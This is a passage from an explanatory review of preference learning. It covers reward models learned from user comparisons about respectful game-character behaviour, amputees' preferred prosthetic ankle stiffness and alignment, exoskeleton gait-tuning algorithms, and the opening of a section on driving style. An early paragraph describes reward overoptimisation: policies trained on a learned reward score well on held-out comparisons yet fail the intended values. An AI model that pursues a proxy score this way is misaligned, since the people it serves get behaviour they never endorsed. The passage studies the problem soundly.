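### Whether the score holds in new situations

Four examples can't cover everything a person might mean by respect. Blair and colleagues respond that the suggested features introduce considerations the clips missed. Their test runs were new to the system, so the 68% shows some ability to generalise, but every run came from the same small game.

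They also did not train a character to maximise the scores. They argue that this matters little, citing an earlier study by Kwon and colleagues in which the accuracy of trained agents closely followed that of the reward model. The simulated firefighters are a counterexample. One version of the method learned only from a fixed set of comparisons and still predicted 91.5% of held-out preferences. Yet policies trained on its scores rated 0 on a measure of how well they served the two values, compared with 40.5 for policies trained on the true scores. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover.

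The remedy that worked was to keep asking for comparisons, including of behaviour from the program's current policies, which raised the rating to 39.0. Blair and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, alternating between training the character and collecting the user's feedback on its behaviour.

### Whether the dialogue shapes the answer

A system that suggests what respect might involve can change what the user means by it. Five of the 21 participants said the suggestions prompted them to rethink or revise their definitions. Two of them said they had started to think about respect in new ways. The clips alone also changed some people's minds.

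The accuracy figures can't show whether this helped participants or steered them, because participants labelled the test runs after the conversation. Suppose a suggestion persuaded Ana that garbage matters. She would then label the runs by her new definition, which the dialogue system had on record. A comparison model working from her earlier explanations would get some wrong. Persuasion would therefore increase the measured benefit of reflection, even if Ana later rejected her new definition.

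Blair and colleagues reply in the 2025 version that people construct their preferences on unfamiliar questions, and that reflection helps them do it. They cite consumer research in which reflection made people report their preferences more accurately. They also point to the car study, where the dialogue system kept its advantage although only one of the nine participants chose to go back and revise. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on changing people's minds, but the evidence is weak because, with so few people, the 12-point advantage had a confidence interval of 4 to 27.

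An experiment could test whether the system steers users by randomly giving them different suggestions, such as garbage or stolen apples. If users ended up caring about whichever one they heard about, part of their definition of respectful behaviour would have come from the suggestions. Asking everyone to label the runs again a month later, without the system, would show whether they still held that definition.

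## Prosthetic ankles: how precisely amputees know what they prefer

Prosthetic ankles are well suited to studying how exact a person's preference can be, because stiffness, unlike respectfulness, has a unit of measurement. An experimenter can change the stiffness between steps, and the wearer can feel the change without having to describe it.

Most modern prosthetic feet are springs that store energy as they bend under the body and return some of it as the wearer pushes off. Stiffness is how strongly the foot resists bending. If the foot is too stiff, landing jars the leg, the heel stays down too long and the knee may straighten too far late in the step. If it is too soft, the front of the foot slaps the ground after the heel lands and later gives way, so the thigh muscles must work harder to keep the wearer steady. Alignment is the angle at which the foot sits on the leg. Poor alignment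 can strain the joints and damage the skin inside the socket, the cup that holds what remains of the limb.

### How clinicians choose a foot

Prosthetists, the clinicians who fit artificial limbs, often start from a manufacturer's table that recommends a stiffness category for the patient's weight and activity level. These categories are rough. In tests of one commercial foot described in the journal editorial *Advances in technology-assisted rehabilitation*, stiffness varied with foot size within the same category. The prosthetist then watches the patient walk and interprets her comments. The patient is unlikely to ask for less stiffness, but she may say that she feels as if she is walking uphill.

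Patients rarely get to compare prosthetic feet, and those who have felt only one stiffness have little basis for preferring another. In *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* (Shepherd and Rouse, 2020), seven prosthetists reported that they tried only one foot 84% of the time when a patient was eligible for a new one.

### Turning a dial

*Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion* (Shepherd, Azocar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a prosthetic foot that lets wearers easily compare stiffnesses from one step to the next. While the foot is in the air, a small motor moves the support under its spring to make the next step stiffer or softer. Eight people with below-knee amputations walked on a treadmill and turned a dial with no end stops or reference point until they found the most comfortable stiffness.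 The experimenters then shifted the stiffness by 25% and asked them to search again, for five searches in all.

The standard deviation of a person's five settings was, on average, 14.2% of their mean. If a wearer's settings averaged 500 newton-metres per radian (the unit of ankle stiffness) and followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them would fall between 429 and 571. Neighbouring stiffness categories of one common commercial foot differ by about 11%, so a single setting would differ from the wearer's average by more than one category roughly four times in ten. Averaging five settings would reduce the typical error to about 6%.

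In a second test, the same people felt two stiffnesses, one after the other, and said whether the second was stiffer or softer. They were right 75% of the time when the difference was 7.7%. People who could detect smaller differences also set the dial more consistently, which suggests that some of the spread in their settings came from the limits of what they could feel. Tolerance may also have contributed, since a wearer who finds everything from 450 to 550 equally comfortable can stop anywhere in that range.

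Preferred stiffness varied far more between wearers than it did for any one wearer. Per kilogram of body weight, it ranged from 3.8 to 10.7, although Shepherd and colleagues report that the manufacturers' tables would have given all eight wearers almost the same recommendation.

### Asking for more or less

In the other method, the experimenter sets the stiffness instead of giving the wearer a dial, and the wearer walks and says only whether she would like it stiffer or softer. One answer reveals little, but plotting the proportion of "softer" answers at each stiffness gives a curve. The table shows the curves for two imaginary wearers who both prefer a stiffness of 500. The first has a sharp preference, with a spread of 5.6%, and the second a blunt one, with a spread of 23%.

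| Stiffness on the trial | Sharp preference: asks for softer | Blunt preference: asks for softer |
|---|---|---|
| 444 | 2% | 31% |
| 472 | 16% | 40% |
| 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 528 | 84% | 60% |
| 556 | 98% | 69% |

The preferred point is where the wearer asks for softer and stiffer equally often. A steeper curve means a sharper preference. A program estimates the preferred point and the steepness by finding the curve that makes the recorded answers most probable. Researchers conventionally report sharpness as the distance from the preferred point at which the wearer asks to move back towards it 84% of the time, which is one standard deviation on a bell curve. That distance is 28 for the first wearer and 115 for the second.

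The formula is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. The curve's steepness corresponds to the rationality coefficient, which measures how consistently a person chooses what she prefers, so a steep curve can go with a mild preference. Steepness reflects noise both in what the wearer feels and in her idea of the ideal foot, and we can't tell from her answers how much comes from each.

Shepherd and Rouse gave seven users 39 such trials each, with walks of about 15 seconds at 13 stiffnesses in random order. They then added 14 to 23 trials close to each person's apparent preference, where the answers are most informative. The users' average spread was 5.6%, compared with 14.2% from the dial. Shepherd and Rouse suggest that people may sense stiffness better when walking over ground at their own pace than on a treadmill, or that the two methods may measure different things. The dial gives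 an answer faster, and users don't have to learn which word goes with which sensation.

### When the prosthetist disagrees

While the users walked, two to four of the prosthetists watched from the side and silently marked an arrow up or down after each of the 39 trials. On average, they preferred a foot 26% stiffer than the one the user preferred. The gap was 40 to 50% for two users and small for two others.

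The prosthetists were also much less consistent, with a spread of 23%. If a user preferred 500, a typical prosthetist would have preferred 630. If he repeatedly watched her walk at 500, he would have asked for a stiffer foot about 82% of the time and a softer one the rest. The true difference in consistency may be larger, because the analysis left out one set of answers from a prosthetist that ran backwards and one user whose answers were too consistent to measure. However, the users had about half an hour of practice on the foot, and the prosthetists had less preparation.

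Neither result shows who was right. Excessive softness may be easier to see, since the prosthetists' notes often mentioned a slapping foot or a drop at the end of the step. Some prosthetists also noticed users masking a change by moving the knee differently, which the user would feel but an observer might miss. Or the prosthetists may have considered a soft foot the more harmful mistake and deliberately erred toward stiffness.

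When each user then worked with one prosthetist to agree on a setting, the setting they chose was not consistently closer to either person's earlier preference. One user with a very precise preference moved a long way towards the prosthetist's, and said afterwards that the prosthetist might know what would be best in the long run. In another pair, the prosthetist left most of the decisions to the user because the changes were too small to see. A system that learned from settings agreed in a clinic would learn partly what the user prefers and partly how much they defer to experts.

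### Whether the preferred stiffness does the wearer any good

A prosthetist would have more reason to accept a patient's preference if it came with a measurable benefit. Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) looked for such a benefit in *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*. Seven users chose their preferred stiffness with a dial. At least two days later, they walked at that stiffness and at settings 15% and 30% above and below it, while the researchers recorded their movements and energy use.

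Energy use did not change measurably across the range of stiffness, so a machine could not have chosen a setting by trying to save energy. Body weight did not predict preference either, although stiffness is usually prescribed by weight. Of 25 measures of movement, only symmetry, meaning how closely the artificial ankle's motion matched the other ankle's, was best near the preferred setting. This result survived a statistical correction for the number of measures tested. Asymmetric walking is linked to knee arthritis in the long term, so a preference for symmetry may matter for health, but a search through 25 measures in seven people can only suggest that preference.

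In separate walking tests, people chose to walk more slowly when the foot was softer than they preferred, but not when it was stiffer. Adjusting the foot to maximise walking speed would therefore avoid making it too soft, but would not identify the stiffness the wearer prefers. The results also give the prosthetists some support, since erring towards stiffness did not slow anyone down in the range tested.

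### One wearer, several preferred settings

Clites and colleagues had people choose the stiffness of their prosthetic foot at three treadmill speeds: their own comfortable pace, 30% slower and 30% faster. Six of the seven preferred a softer foot at their comfortable pace than at either other speed. The researchers had expected preferred stiffness to change steadily with speed, and fitted a U-shaped curve only after a straight line failed to fit, so the finding needs to be replicated. They suggest that a soft foot stores more energy but feels less secure at an awkward speed. If they are right, a foot set at the wearer's comfortable pace will be too soft when she hurries.

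Slopes have a larger effect. In *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*, Shepherd, Simon and colleagues (2021) used a motorised ankle that tilts the foot while it is off the ground. After each trial, users said whether they wanted the toes up or down. The standard test had 35 trials for each surface. The first 14 tested each of seven angles twice. A program then chose the angles for the other 21 to give as much information as possible about which angle the user preferred and how sharp the preference was.

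The seven people analysed had sharp preferences. On level ground, when the foot was 1.5° from their preferred angle, about half a turn of the screw a prosthetist uses to adjust it, they asked to move it back toward that angle 84% of the time. On a 10° ramp, the preferred angle moved by an average of 7.8° toes-up going uphill and 5.3° toes-down going downhill. Preferences were about as sharp there, with the same 84% reached at 2.1° uphill and 1.2° downhill. A foot left at its level-ground angle would therefore be so far from the preferred one that an average wearer would ask for a change on practically every climb and descent.

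She has three stable preferences, one for each surface, but a tuning program that didn't record the slope would treat them as a single vague preference. If she answered equally often on all three surfaces, her pooled answers would have a spread of between 5° and 6°, and the program would settle on an angle less than 1° from the one she likes on level ground.

An average correction for slopes doesn't suit everyone. Uphill, individual preferences ranged from 2.9° to 15.7° above the level-ground angle. Raising everyone's toes by the average of 7.8° would leave the person at the low end 4.9° from their preferred angle, compared with 2.9° if no correction were made. The person at the high end would still be 7.9° short. Shepherd and colleagues argue that a universal correction could still bring substantial benefits, but that ideally each wearer would have their own.

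Preferences for other features of a prosthetic foot also depend on context. *Biomechanical effects of adding an articulating toe joint* compared a flexible toe with a locked one across six walking tasks, and only four participants preferred the same version in every task.

Once a wearer's settings are known, the device has to recognise which one applies. Shepherd and colleagues propose measuring the slope with sensors in the leg during the first step on a ramp and correcting the angle before the second. Finding out the wearer's preferences may be harder. An eighth recruit could not give usable answers, and another kept forgetting which direction was which and could not do the standard test on the ramp, so the 1.5° figure describes only people who managed the task. Shepherd and colleagues doubt that the up-or-down question would work for alignment in a clinic, and suggest a choice between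 two settings or a dial instead.

The same experiment shows that the precision of a preference is a poor guide to its importance. Tilting the foot towards the slope of the ramp cut the highest pressures at the front of the socket by about 40% uphill and 50% downhill, yet ratings of socket comfort changed only mildly. Uphill, comfort peaked at 5.5°, about 3° below the average angle people asked for. They may have been choosing for another reason, such as how smoothly the leg rolled over the foot.

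### Whether a preference lasts beyond the clinic

All these preferences come from people who had spent minutes or hours on an unfamiliar foot, and wearers can go on adjusting their walking for weeks after getting a new one. Laboratory conditions also differ from those at home. For example, the 2018 experiment used a foot without a shoe, and shoes change the stiffness. Clites and colleagues brought their users back at least two days later but tested them at settings around those from the first visit. Giving them the dial again would have been an easy first check on whether they still preferred those settings.

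*Assessing the effects of prosthetic foot stiffness and foot preference on stability* (Ho, Halsne and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to test the question directly. The researchers planned to recruit 60 people and finish collecting data in July 2026. In the laboratory, each participant tries three commercial feet and a robotic foot that imitates them. The participant then wears each commercial foot at home for a week. A sock hides the markings so that brand loyalty can't affect the ratings. The analysis compares the brief "test-drive" ratings with stability, confidence and preference after the week at home.

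If the two rankings agree, clinics could let patients try many feet in one visit. If they disagree, it will be harder to tell why, because a participant might have changed her preference or found that she climbs more stairs in daily life than she did in the laboratory. The laboratory tests include slopes and uneven ground, which makes the second explanation less likely. A week may also be too short. CDMRP, a US military medical research programme, describes a similar study in which participants wear each foot for two weeks.

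### Tuning to a target and tuning to a person

Powered prostheses add motors and many more settings. One team needed to adjust 24 of a powered leg's 140 settings for each user, which took up to five hours. Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, who cite that case, automated the job for four settings of a knee already on the market. Every six strides, their program compares the knee's largest and smallest angles with target values and adjusts the settings. It uses a policy learned beforehand from one person's walking. Its reward function is

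reward = −(sum of squared angle errors + 0.3 × sum of squared adjustments)

with each error scaled by the normal range of that angle. Nothing in it depends on what the wearer thinks of the result.

The program reached its targets in 8 to 18 adjustments, or 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. The three people who tested it had no amputation and wore the knee on an adapter, so the times may not apply to prosthesis users. Liu and colleagues defined success by the target angles, not by clinical benefit or preference. They chose to aim for a target partly because earlier programs that searched for a single best setting had not outperformed generic control for prosthesis users.

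A prosthesis that copies non-disabled movement can be wrong for its wearer. In *A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy* (2026), a robotic leg at first used the joint angles that non-disabled people have when their foot touches the ground. On downhill slopes and stairs going down, these angles bent the knee too much and pointed the toes too far down, which made users unstable. The researchers had to shift the angles by up to 10°.

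*A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control* (Reznick, Best and Gregg, 2025) started with the wearer's preferences instead. A man with an above-knee amputation tried a high and a low version of each setting on a powered leg and said which he preferred. A prosthetist then adjusted the leg by hand, starting from those choices. The two versions were far apart so that both men could learn what each setting did before fine-tuning.

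The two approaches could be combined, with the wearer choosing the target and a program finding the settings that produce it. Liu and colleagues tested part of this by giving one participant a second target with less knee bend as the leg swings forward. The program reached it in eight adjustments, which counted as a success. But his swing became much more variable, and the researchers suspect he felt his toes were passing too close to the floor. Asking him whether he wanted more bend or less would have tested that suspicion.

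## Exoskeletons: searching for a wearer's preferred assistance

A lower-limb exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn over the legs. Some models move the legs of people who cannot walk, while others add a push at the hip or ankle to assist walking. The experiments on prosthetic ankles mostly changed one setting at a time, but an exoskeleton has several settings whose effects depend on one another. For example, a strong push at the hip may feel good only if it comes early in the step. Four settings with ten levels each make 10,000 combinations, so a wearer who tires after trying 30 has felt 0.3% of them.

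Engineers approach the problem through *human-in-the-loop optimisation*, trying settings on the wearer and using her response to choose the next one. The response is usually *metabolic cost*, the energy her body uses, which researchers calculate from her breath. Some researchers use her preference instead. The survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists fast optimisation from few trials among the field's main challenges.

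### Learning from one comparison at a time

For some exoskeletons, energy use is no guide to which gait the wearer prefers. Atalante, made by Wandercraft, moves the legs with 12 motorised joints, so the wearer can walk without effort. To make walking in Atalante as comfortable as possible, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues built CoSpar, an algorithm that learns from pairwise comparisons (*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, 2019). While testing it, they also measured the wearers' energy use and found that it did not indicate which gait people preferred.

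CoSpar estimates the score of each gait with a *Gaussian process*. This statistical model treats the unknown scores as random quantities following bell curves, and assumes that similar settings have similar scores. It gives every setting, tried or untried, a best estimate and a standard deviation, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The designer chooses how quickly the similarity in scores fades as settings get further apart. In the step-length experiment, if the correlation formula took its usual form, the correlation between scores before any answers came in was 0.95 for steps 1 cm apart, 0.61 for steps 3 cm apart, and almost zero for steps 10 cm apart.

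Suppose a wearer tries a step of 10 cm, then one of 16 cm, and prefers the longer one. Before she answers, every step length has an estimated score of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. If her answer contains no error, the model changes as follows:

| Step length | Estimated score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | −0.47 | 0.88 |
| 10 cm | −0.52 | 0.85 |
| 13 cm | 0 | 1.00 |
| 16 cm | +0.52 | 0.85 |
| 18 cm | +0.47 | 0.88 |

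She has never tried 18 cm, but its estimate has risen almost as much as the estimate for 16 cm. The estimate for 13 cm hasn't moved, because that step is equally similar to the one she liked and the one she didn't.

To pick the next trial, CoSpar randomly draws one complete set of scores that is plausible given the estimates and their uncertainty. The exoskeleton then walks with whichever gait scores highest in that draw. In the example, 13 cm would beat 16 cm in roughly a quarter of the draws, so the program sometimes tries a gait simply because its score is uncertain. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and the trials cluster around the gaits she seems to like.

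The wearer compares each new gait only with the one before, because people had trouble remembering more than two. She can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. The program then records the suggested gait as better than the one she just tried. Because she hasn't felt the suggested gait yet, Tucker and colleagues let the designer give suggestions less weight than comparisons. In their simulations, suggestions always sped up the search.

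Three people without walking impairments tested CoSpar on 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. Within five trials, the program had narrowed each person's preferred step length to a fairly small range. After 20 trials, each person tried the gaits with the highest, average and lowest estimated scores, in random order and without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All three people's rankings matched the estimates, which would happen by chance once in 216 attempts. But it is much easier to tell a favourite from a least favourite than from a similar step length, so the true favourites could have been a centimetre or two away from the estimated ones.

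### Searching along a line

CoSpar has to recalculate its estimates after every answer, using a table of how closely each pair of gaits is related. With 10,000 gaits, the table has 100 million entries. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, found the waiting time inconvenient with four settings and the calculation impracticable with five or more. Their successor to CoSpar, LineCoSpar, considers only a small part of the space in each round:

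1. It starts from the gait with the highest estimated score so far.
2. It draws a line through that gait in a random direction. The line can change several settings together, for example by making steps both longer and slower.
3. It spaces candidate gaits evenly along the line and adds the gaits that the wearer has already tried or suggested.
4. It estimates scores for these candidates only, and picks one by a random draw, as CoSpar does.
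5. The wearer compares that gait with the previous one, and the next line goes through the new favourite.

With ten candidates on each line, the program would handle at most 68 gaits by the thirtieth round, whether there were two settings or twenty.

This saves computing time but does not by itself make each of the wearer's answers more informative. The program still depends on similar gaits feeling similar. It works particularly well when preferences for different settings are correlated, as they would be if people who liked short steps also liked quick ones. In simulations with six settings, LineCoSpar was choosing good gaits after about 20 trials when the simulated wearer also made suggestions.

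Tucker and colleagues then tried it on six people who had never worn an exoskeleton. Over 30 trials in about an hour, it adjusted the length, duration, width and height of their steps and two pelvis angles. Their preferred step lengths ranged from 8 cm to 18 cm, almost the whole range available.

Wearers also seemed to want different kinds of stability. For each of the six wearers, the researchers fitted a formula for comfortable walking to the other five people's choices and used it to predict that wearer's own. This predicted between 62.5 and 100% of the choices for five wearers, but only 12.5% for the sixth. The sixth wearer liked the body's weight to stay close above the point of support, and a formula that gave higher scores for exactly this predicted all of that person's choices. The percentages are based on few comparisons, but 12.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. A gait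 chosen to suit the majority would probably have suited this wearer poorly.

### Asking for fewer answers

Two later studies applied preference search to lighter exoskeletons that assist the hip while the wearer does most of the work of walking. The motors push the thigh back (extension) while the foot is on the ground and forward (flexion) as the leg swings.

Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted sum of six features: the strength, peak time and rise time of each push. They generated 40 patterns of assistance at random and asked each wearer to compare 12 pairs. Wearers walked for 20 seconds with each pattern in a pair and five seconds unassisted in between, so the 12 comparisons took only nine minutes of walking.

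The program needs so few answers because it has only six weights to learn, but a weighted sum can't describe a preference for a middle value. If a later push is better at one point in the range, it is better at every point. All eight wearers ended up with an extension push that peaked close to the earliest time allowed, at an average of 10.9% of the stride in a range of 10 to 20%. They may have wanted it that early, or even earlier. But the model could not have represented a wearer who liked 13% better than both 10% and 16%. Ramella and colleagues acknowledge the weighted-sum assumption as a limitation.

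Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, went back to the Gaussian process and changed how the program picks its trials. It draws 90% of its candidates from a region that moves towards the patterns with the best scores so far, and the rest from the whole range. It then ranks the candidates by

estimated score + bonus × uncertainty

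and picks two for the wearer to compare, one with a larger bonus and one with a smaller. This pairs an adventurous choice with a safer one. The bonus also shrinks as the search goes on, so that the program explores less, although at the published rate it falls by only about 10% over 20 rounds.

When a wearer can't choose between two patterns, LineCoSpar ignores the answer of "no preference". Liu and colleagues' program records it as one vote for each pattern, which leaves the estimated scores unchanged but makes the program more certain of them. Recording it this way is reasonable if the two patterns really are equally good for her, but less so if she was tired and not paying attention.

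| Search | Wearers | Settings | Comparisons | How the result fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | 3 | 1 (one wearer also tested pairs of settings) | Up to 19, plus suggestions | Blind rankings of three gaits matched the estimates |
| LineCoSpar | 6, all new to exoskeletons | 6 | Up to 29, plus suggestions | Beat random gaits in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 12 | Mostly beat altered versions of itself, but not for 4 wearers when the rise times changed |
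| Liu and colleagues | 5, all used to the device | 6 | 20 for each search | Beat random patterns in 90.7% of comparisons |

Liu and colleagues describe earlier preference methods as typically limited to four settings, but their table of competing methods omits LineCoSpar, which had searched six. It isn't clear that their method is less work for the wearer. Twenty comparisons between new pairs can require 40 bouts of walking, whereas LineCoSpar got up to 29 comparisons from 30 bouts by comparing each gait with the previous one. None of these studies tested both methods on the same people with the same device, so the difference between 20 wins in 24 and 90.7% could be due to the wearers' experience or the range of patterns available.

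The 90.7% figure also has to be worked out, because the paper gives the number of checks after each search as two in one place and five in another. Five fits the results. With two searches at each of three walking speeds, each of the five people would have made 30 checks, or 150 in total, and 136 wins out of 150 is 90.7%.

### Better than random is not the same as best

If a wearer never made a mistake, the share of random gaits that her chosen gait beat would give its rank among all the possible gaits. A gait that won 20 of 24 comparisons would rank above about 83% of the alternatives. Six settings with ten levels each give a million combinations, so she would still prefer some 170,000 of them to the chosen gait. The true rank may be higher, since wearers sometimes choose the worse gait by mistake, but beating random gaits can't show that a search has found the wearer's favourite.

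The average also doesn't show that the program failed for one wearer. Four of the six LineCoSpar wearers preferred the program's choice every time and a fifth did so three times out of four, but the sixth preferred a random gait three times out of four. Either the 30 trials had produced nothing useful for that wearer, or the wearer's answers were too inconsistent to learn from.

Ramella and colleagues ran a harder test that compared each favourite with altered versions of itself. The alterations were still large, changing the peak strength by 2 newton-metres within a range of 3, and the timings by 7% of the stride within a range of 10%. Half the wearers did not reliably prefer their own setting when the rise times changed. Ramella and colleagues suggest that wearers care less about how quickly a push builds up once it peaks at the right time and strength. If so, a designer could fix the rise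 times and use the wearer's answers to tune the other four settings.

Wearers tended to reject assistance that pushed against the movement of the leg, a pattern the program was not designed to look for. A device can measure this directly by multiplying the motor's turning force by the speed of the joint, so it could avoid the worst assistance patterns before collecting any feedback from the wearer.

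### Giving the wearer the controls

Wearers can also search for their preferred settings themselves. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, gave 11 young adults a thumbstick remote control to use while they walked on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton. They could adjust the timing of four points in the stride: the peaks of the device's two pushes and the switches from one direction to the other. None had worn an exoskeleton before, and they first practised walking in it for about five minutes.

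All 11 participants found a setting they were happy with, in 10.9 minutes on average and 16.2 at most. The typical participant tried about 30 settings, for 19 seconds each. One tried 111, for about six seconds each, and took no longer than the others. Preferences for some timings differed between people by as much as 22.5% of a stride.

The remote let wearers change several timings before feeling the result, but in 97.5% of cases they changed only one. Changing one timing at a time can keep a wearer from finding settings she would prefer. For example, she might like a later extension push only if the switch to flexion also comes later. Changing either one alone would then make walking worse, and she may return to her original settings. LineCoSpar can change both at once because it searches along lines that can run in any direction.

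Some participants also explored only one side of the starting value for certain timings. Everyone started from the same setting, so this limited exploration could have biased their final choices towards it. Schäfer and colleagues think the effect was small because the choices varied so much, but choices can vary widely and still be too close to the start. The team recommends random starting points for future studies and suggests letting the wearer find a promising region by hand before an algorithm refines it.

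The easiest timing to tune was the switch from extension to flexion. Participants agreed on it most closely, even though its starting value was further from their average choice than that of any other timing. The researchers think a change of direction is easier to feel than a peak, especially while the foot is on the ground. A search could therefore begin with a narrower range for that timing, or even fix it for everyone.

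### Preference and energy as targets

Schäfer and colleagues asked participants only what they preferred, but the preferred assistance also saved them a good deal of effort. With it, they used 16.6% less metabolic energy than when they wore the same device with its motors inactive. Individual savings ranged from 12 to 22%. Allowing for the device's weight, the researchers estimate a saving of about 13% compared with not wearing it.

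The researchers then shifted each timing separately by 4 and 8% of the stride, both earlier and later, and energy use did not change significantly. For example, if a push had peaked at 20% of the stride, it could have peaked anywhere from 12 to 28% without a clear increase in energy use. Energy use was just as poor a guide to preferred stiffness in the prosthetic ankle experiments. An algorithm that minimised energy would have little basis for choosing between these settings, even if the wearer preferred one.

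The experiment doesn't show whether wearers cared about shifts of that size, because it measured energy at the shifted timings but didn't ask people to compare them with their favourites. Wearers' adjustments during tuning averaged about 4% of a stride, which suggests that changes of 4% were worth trying, but not that they made a noticeable difference.

The comparison with an inactive device also can't show how much of the saving came from personalisation. A standard pattern might have saved just as much, since many people could have tolerated a shift of 8%. But a standard pattern would differ from a person's favourite in all four timings, and by more than 8% for some people. The study was small for such a noisy measurement, and the result for the peak of the extension push was not far from significance (p = 0.08).

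The settings wearers prefer may still differ from those that save the most energy. Schäfer and colleagues found that participants preferred the switch from extension to flexion at 44% of the stride on average. An earlier study they cite, which tuned both pushes to save energy, put it at 33%. The gap is wider than the shifts that proved harmless, but the two studies used different devices. Schäfer's participants also all started from the same late timing and moved it earlier, so they may have stopped before reaching the timing they would have liked best.

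Speed is the clearest advantage of asking for preferences. To measure energy use at one setting, Liu and colleagues had people walk for five minutes and averaged the last three. At that rate, testing 30 settings would take two and a half hours. Algorithms that try to reduce the wearer's energy use rely on faster estimates, but a comparable search over four timings still took twice as long as self-tuning. The fixed running time of the energy search may explain much of that difference. Schäfer and colleagues worked out when the search had settled, and by that measure self-tuning was only slightly faster.

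Neither target covers everything that matters to the wearer. Participants also rated their *sense of agency*, the feeling of being in control of their own movements. It averaged 0.80 out of 1 with the motors inactive and 0.49 with the preferred assistance, and fell for all but one person. Participants could choose only when the device pushed, not how hard or whether it pushed at all, so these ratings don't show that people prefer to give up control. The researchers also didn't measure the sense of agency at other timings, so they can't say whether the preferred setting felt more or less controllable than the alternatives.

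Saving energy is a sensible goal for a hiker who wants to go further, and the hiker can choose by preference among the many settings that save about the same amount. That goal is irrelevant for people whose legs the exoskeleton moves for them. These wearers have the most to gain from a preference search, but everyone in these studies could walk unaided, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences.

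### A wearer who is still learning

People learn to walk in an exoskeleton over hours, a change that the discussion so far has ignored. In an earlier study described by Schäfer and colleagues, energy savings kept growing until people had walked in the device for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. In another, two half-hour training sessions added 8.6% to the saving. Schäfer and colleagues' own participants chose their settings after a few minutes' practice, probably before most of that learning had happened.

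Those results concern energy, but comfort changes with practice too. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues (2026) tested ten young adults in a treadmill exoskeleton that moved their legs along a fixed path. Each person walked for two minutes with each of three gaits: one predicted from details such as height, age and weight, one averaged over a group of people, and one recorded from a randomly chosen stranger. The order varied from person to person.

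Personalising the gait did not significantly change overall comfort, naturalness or enjoyment. The personalised gait had the lowest mean comfort rating, at 3.3 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the average gait and 3.7 for the stranger's. People also reported more physical strain with it than with the average gait. Experience did make a difference, as whichever gait people tried third scored about 1.4 points higher for both comfort and naturalness than whichever they tried first.

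This is weak evidence against personalisation, because the personalised gait was barely tailored to the individual. When the researchers tested their predictions on people whose real gait they knew, the personalised version was slightly more accurate than the average gait at the knee (an error of 5.8° compared with 6.4°) and slightly less accurate at the hip (7.6° compared with 7.0° for bending). It also relied on body measurements, without asking participants what they liked, so two people with the same measurements but opposite tastes would get the same gait.

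The effect of experience is a more serious problem for the search algorithms. CoSpar and LineCoSpar compare each gait with the previous one, and a wearer who is still getting used to the device will tend to favour the later one. If familiarity adds 0.4 to the score between one trial and the next, she will choose the later of two equally good gaits 60% of the time. The algorithms treat her errors as random, but these errors all favour the later gait, so over a series of trials the algorithms will overrate gaits tried late. Repeating an early gait near the end would reveal the problem. When both gaits in a pair are new, randomising their order prevents the bias from consistently favouring one kind of candidate.

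Wearers may not notice when the order of the trials affects their rankings. Luciani and colleagues' participants rated their confidence in their overall ranking of the three gaits at 8.2 out of 10, although the rankings followed the order of the trials more closely than they followed the gaits.

### Whether an early favourite lasts

In a 2022 study of ankle exoskeletons by Ingraham and colleagues, people adjusted the strength and timing of the push without seeing the values. Schäfer and colleagues report that these participants reliably found their preferred setting, as amputees did when they tuned the stiffness of a prosthetic foot. A setting that someone can find again reflects more than noise, but it may change as they gain experience.

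There are signs that a wearer's preferred level of assistance changes with experience. Luciani and colleagues cite earlier research in which people new to exoskeletons preferred less assistance. If first-time users come to want more as they learn to trust the device, a setting chosen on the first day will be too weak a month later. But a difference between newcomers and experienced users doesn't prove that anyone's preference changed, because people who dislike strong assistance may stop volunteering for exoskeleton studies.

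To find out, researchers would need to have the same people tune the device twice on the first day, to measure noise, and again after several hours of walking spread over a week or more, starting from a random setting each time. Each person would then compare their old and new favourite settings without knowing which was which. If they reliably chose the new one, their preference would have drifted.

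Even then, the device might have caused the change. A wearer who spends a week with an early push may adapt her walking to it and then find a late push uncomfortable, which would make her first choice look lasting. Researchers could check by having some people practise with their preferred setting and others with a setting chosen at random. If the second group came to prefer the random setting, a later search would partly be measuring the effect of practice.

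Until somebody runs such a test, the practical answer is to tune again. Eleven minutes is short enough to repeat every few weeks, and Schäfer and colleagues mention quick retuning as an advantage of their method. The search algorithms would need to change, because they give an answer from the first minute as much weight as one from the last. Tucker and colleagues list preferences that change over time as a problem for future work. The formula in the original CoSpar paper already allows a different level of noise for each answer, so a designer could treat older answers as noisier and give them less weight. If that weight falls too fast, the program will respond to noise, and if it falls too slowly, the program will keep relying on preferences the wearer had before learning to walk in the device.

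## Driving style: whether a car should drive as its owner does

Unlike first-time exoskeleton users, most car owners have years of experience, and a car can record how they drive. An automated car could therefore learn its owner's driving style before it first drives her, but she will like the result only if she wants to be driven the way she drives.

### Measuring a style and copying it

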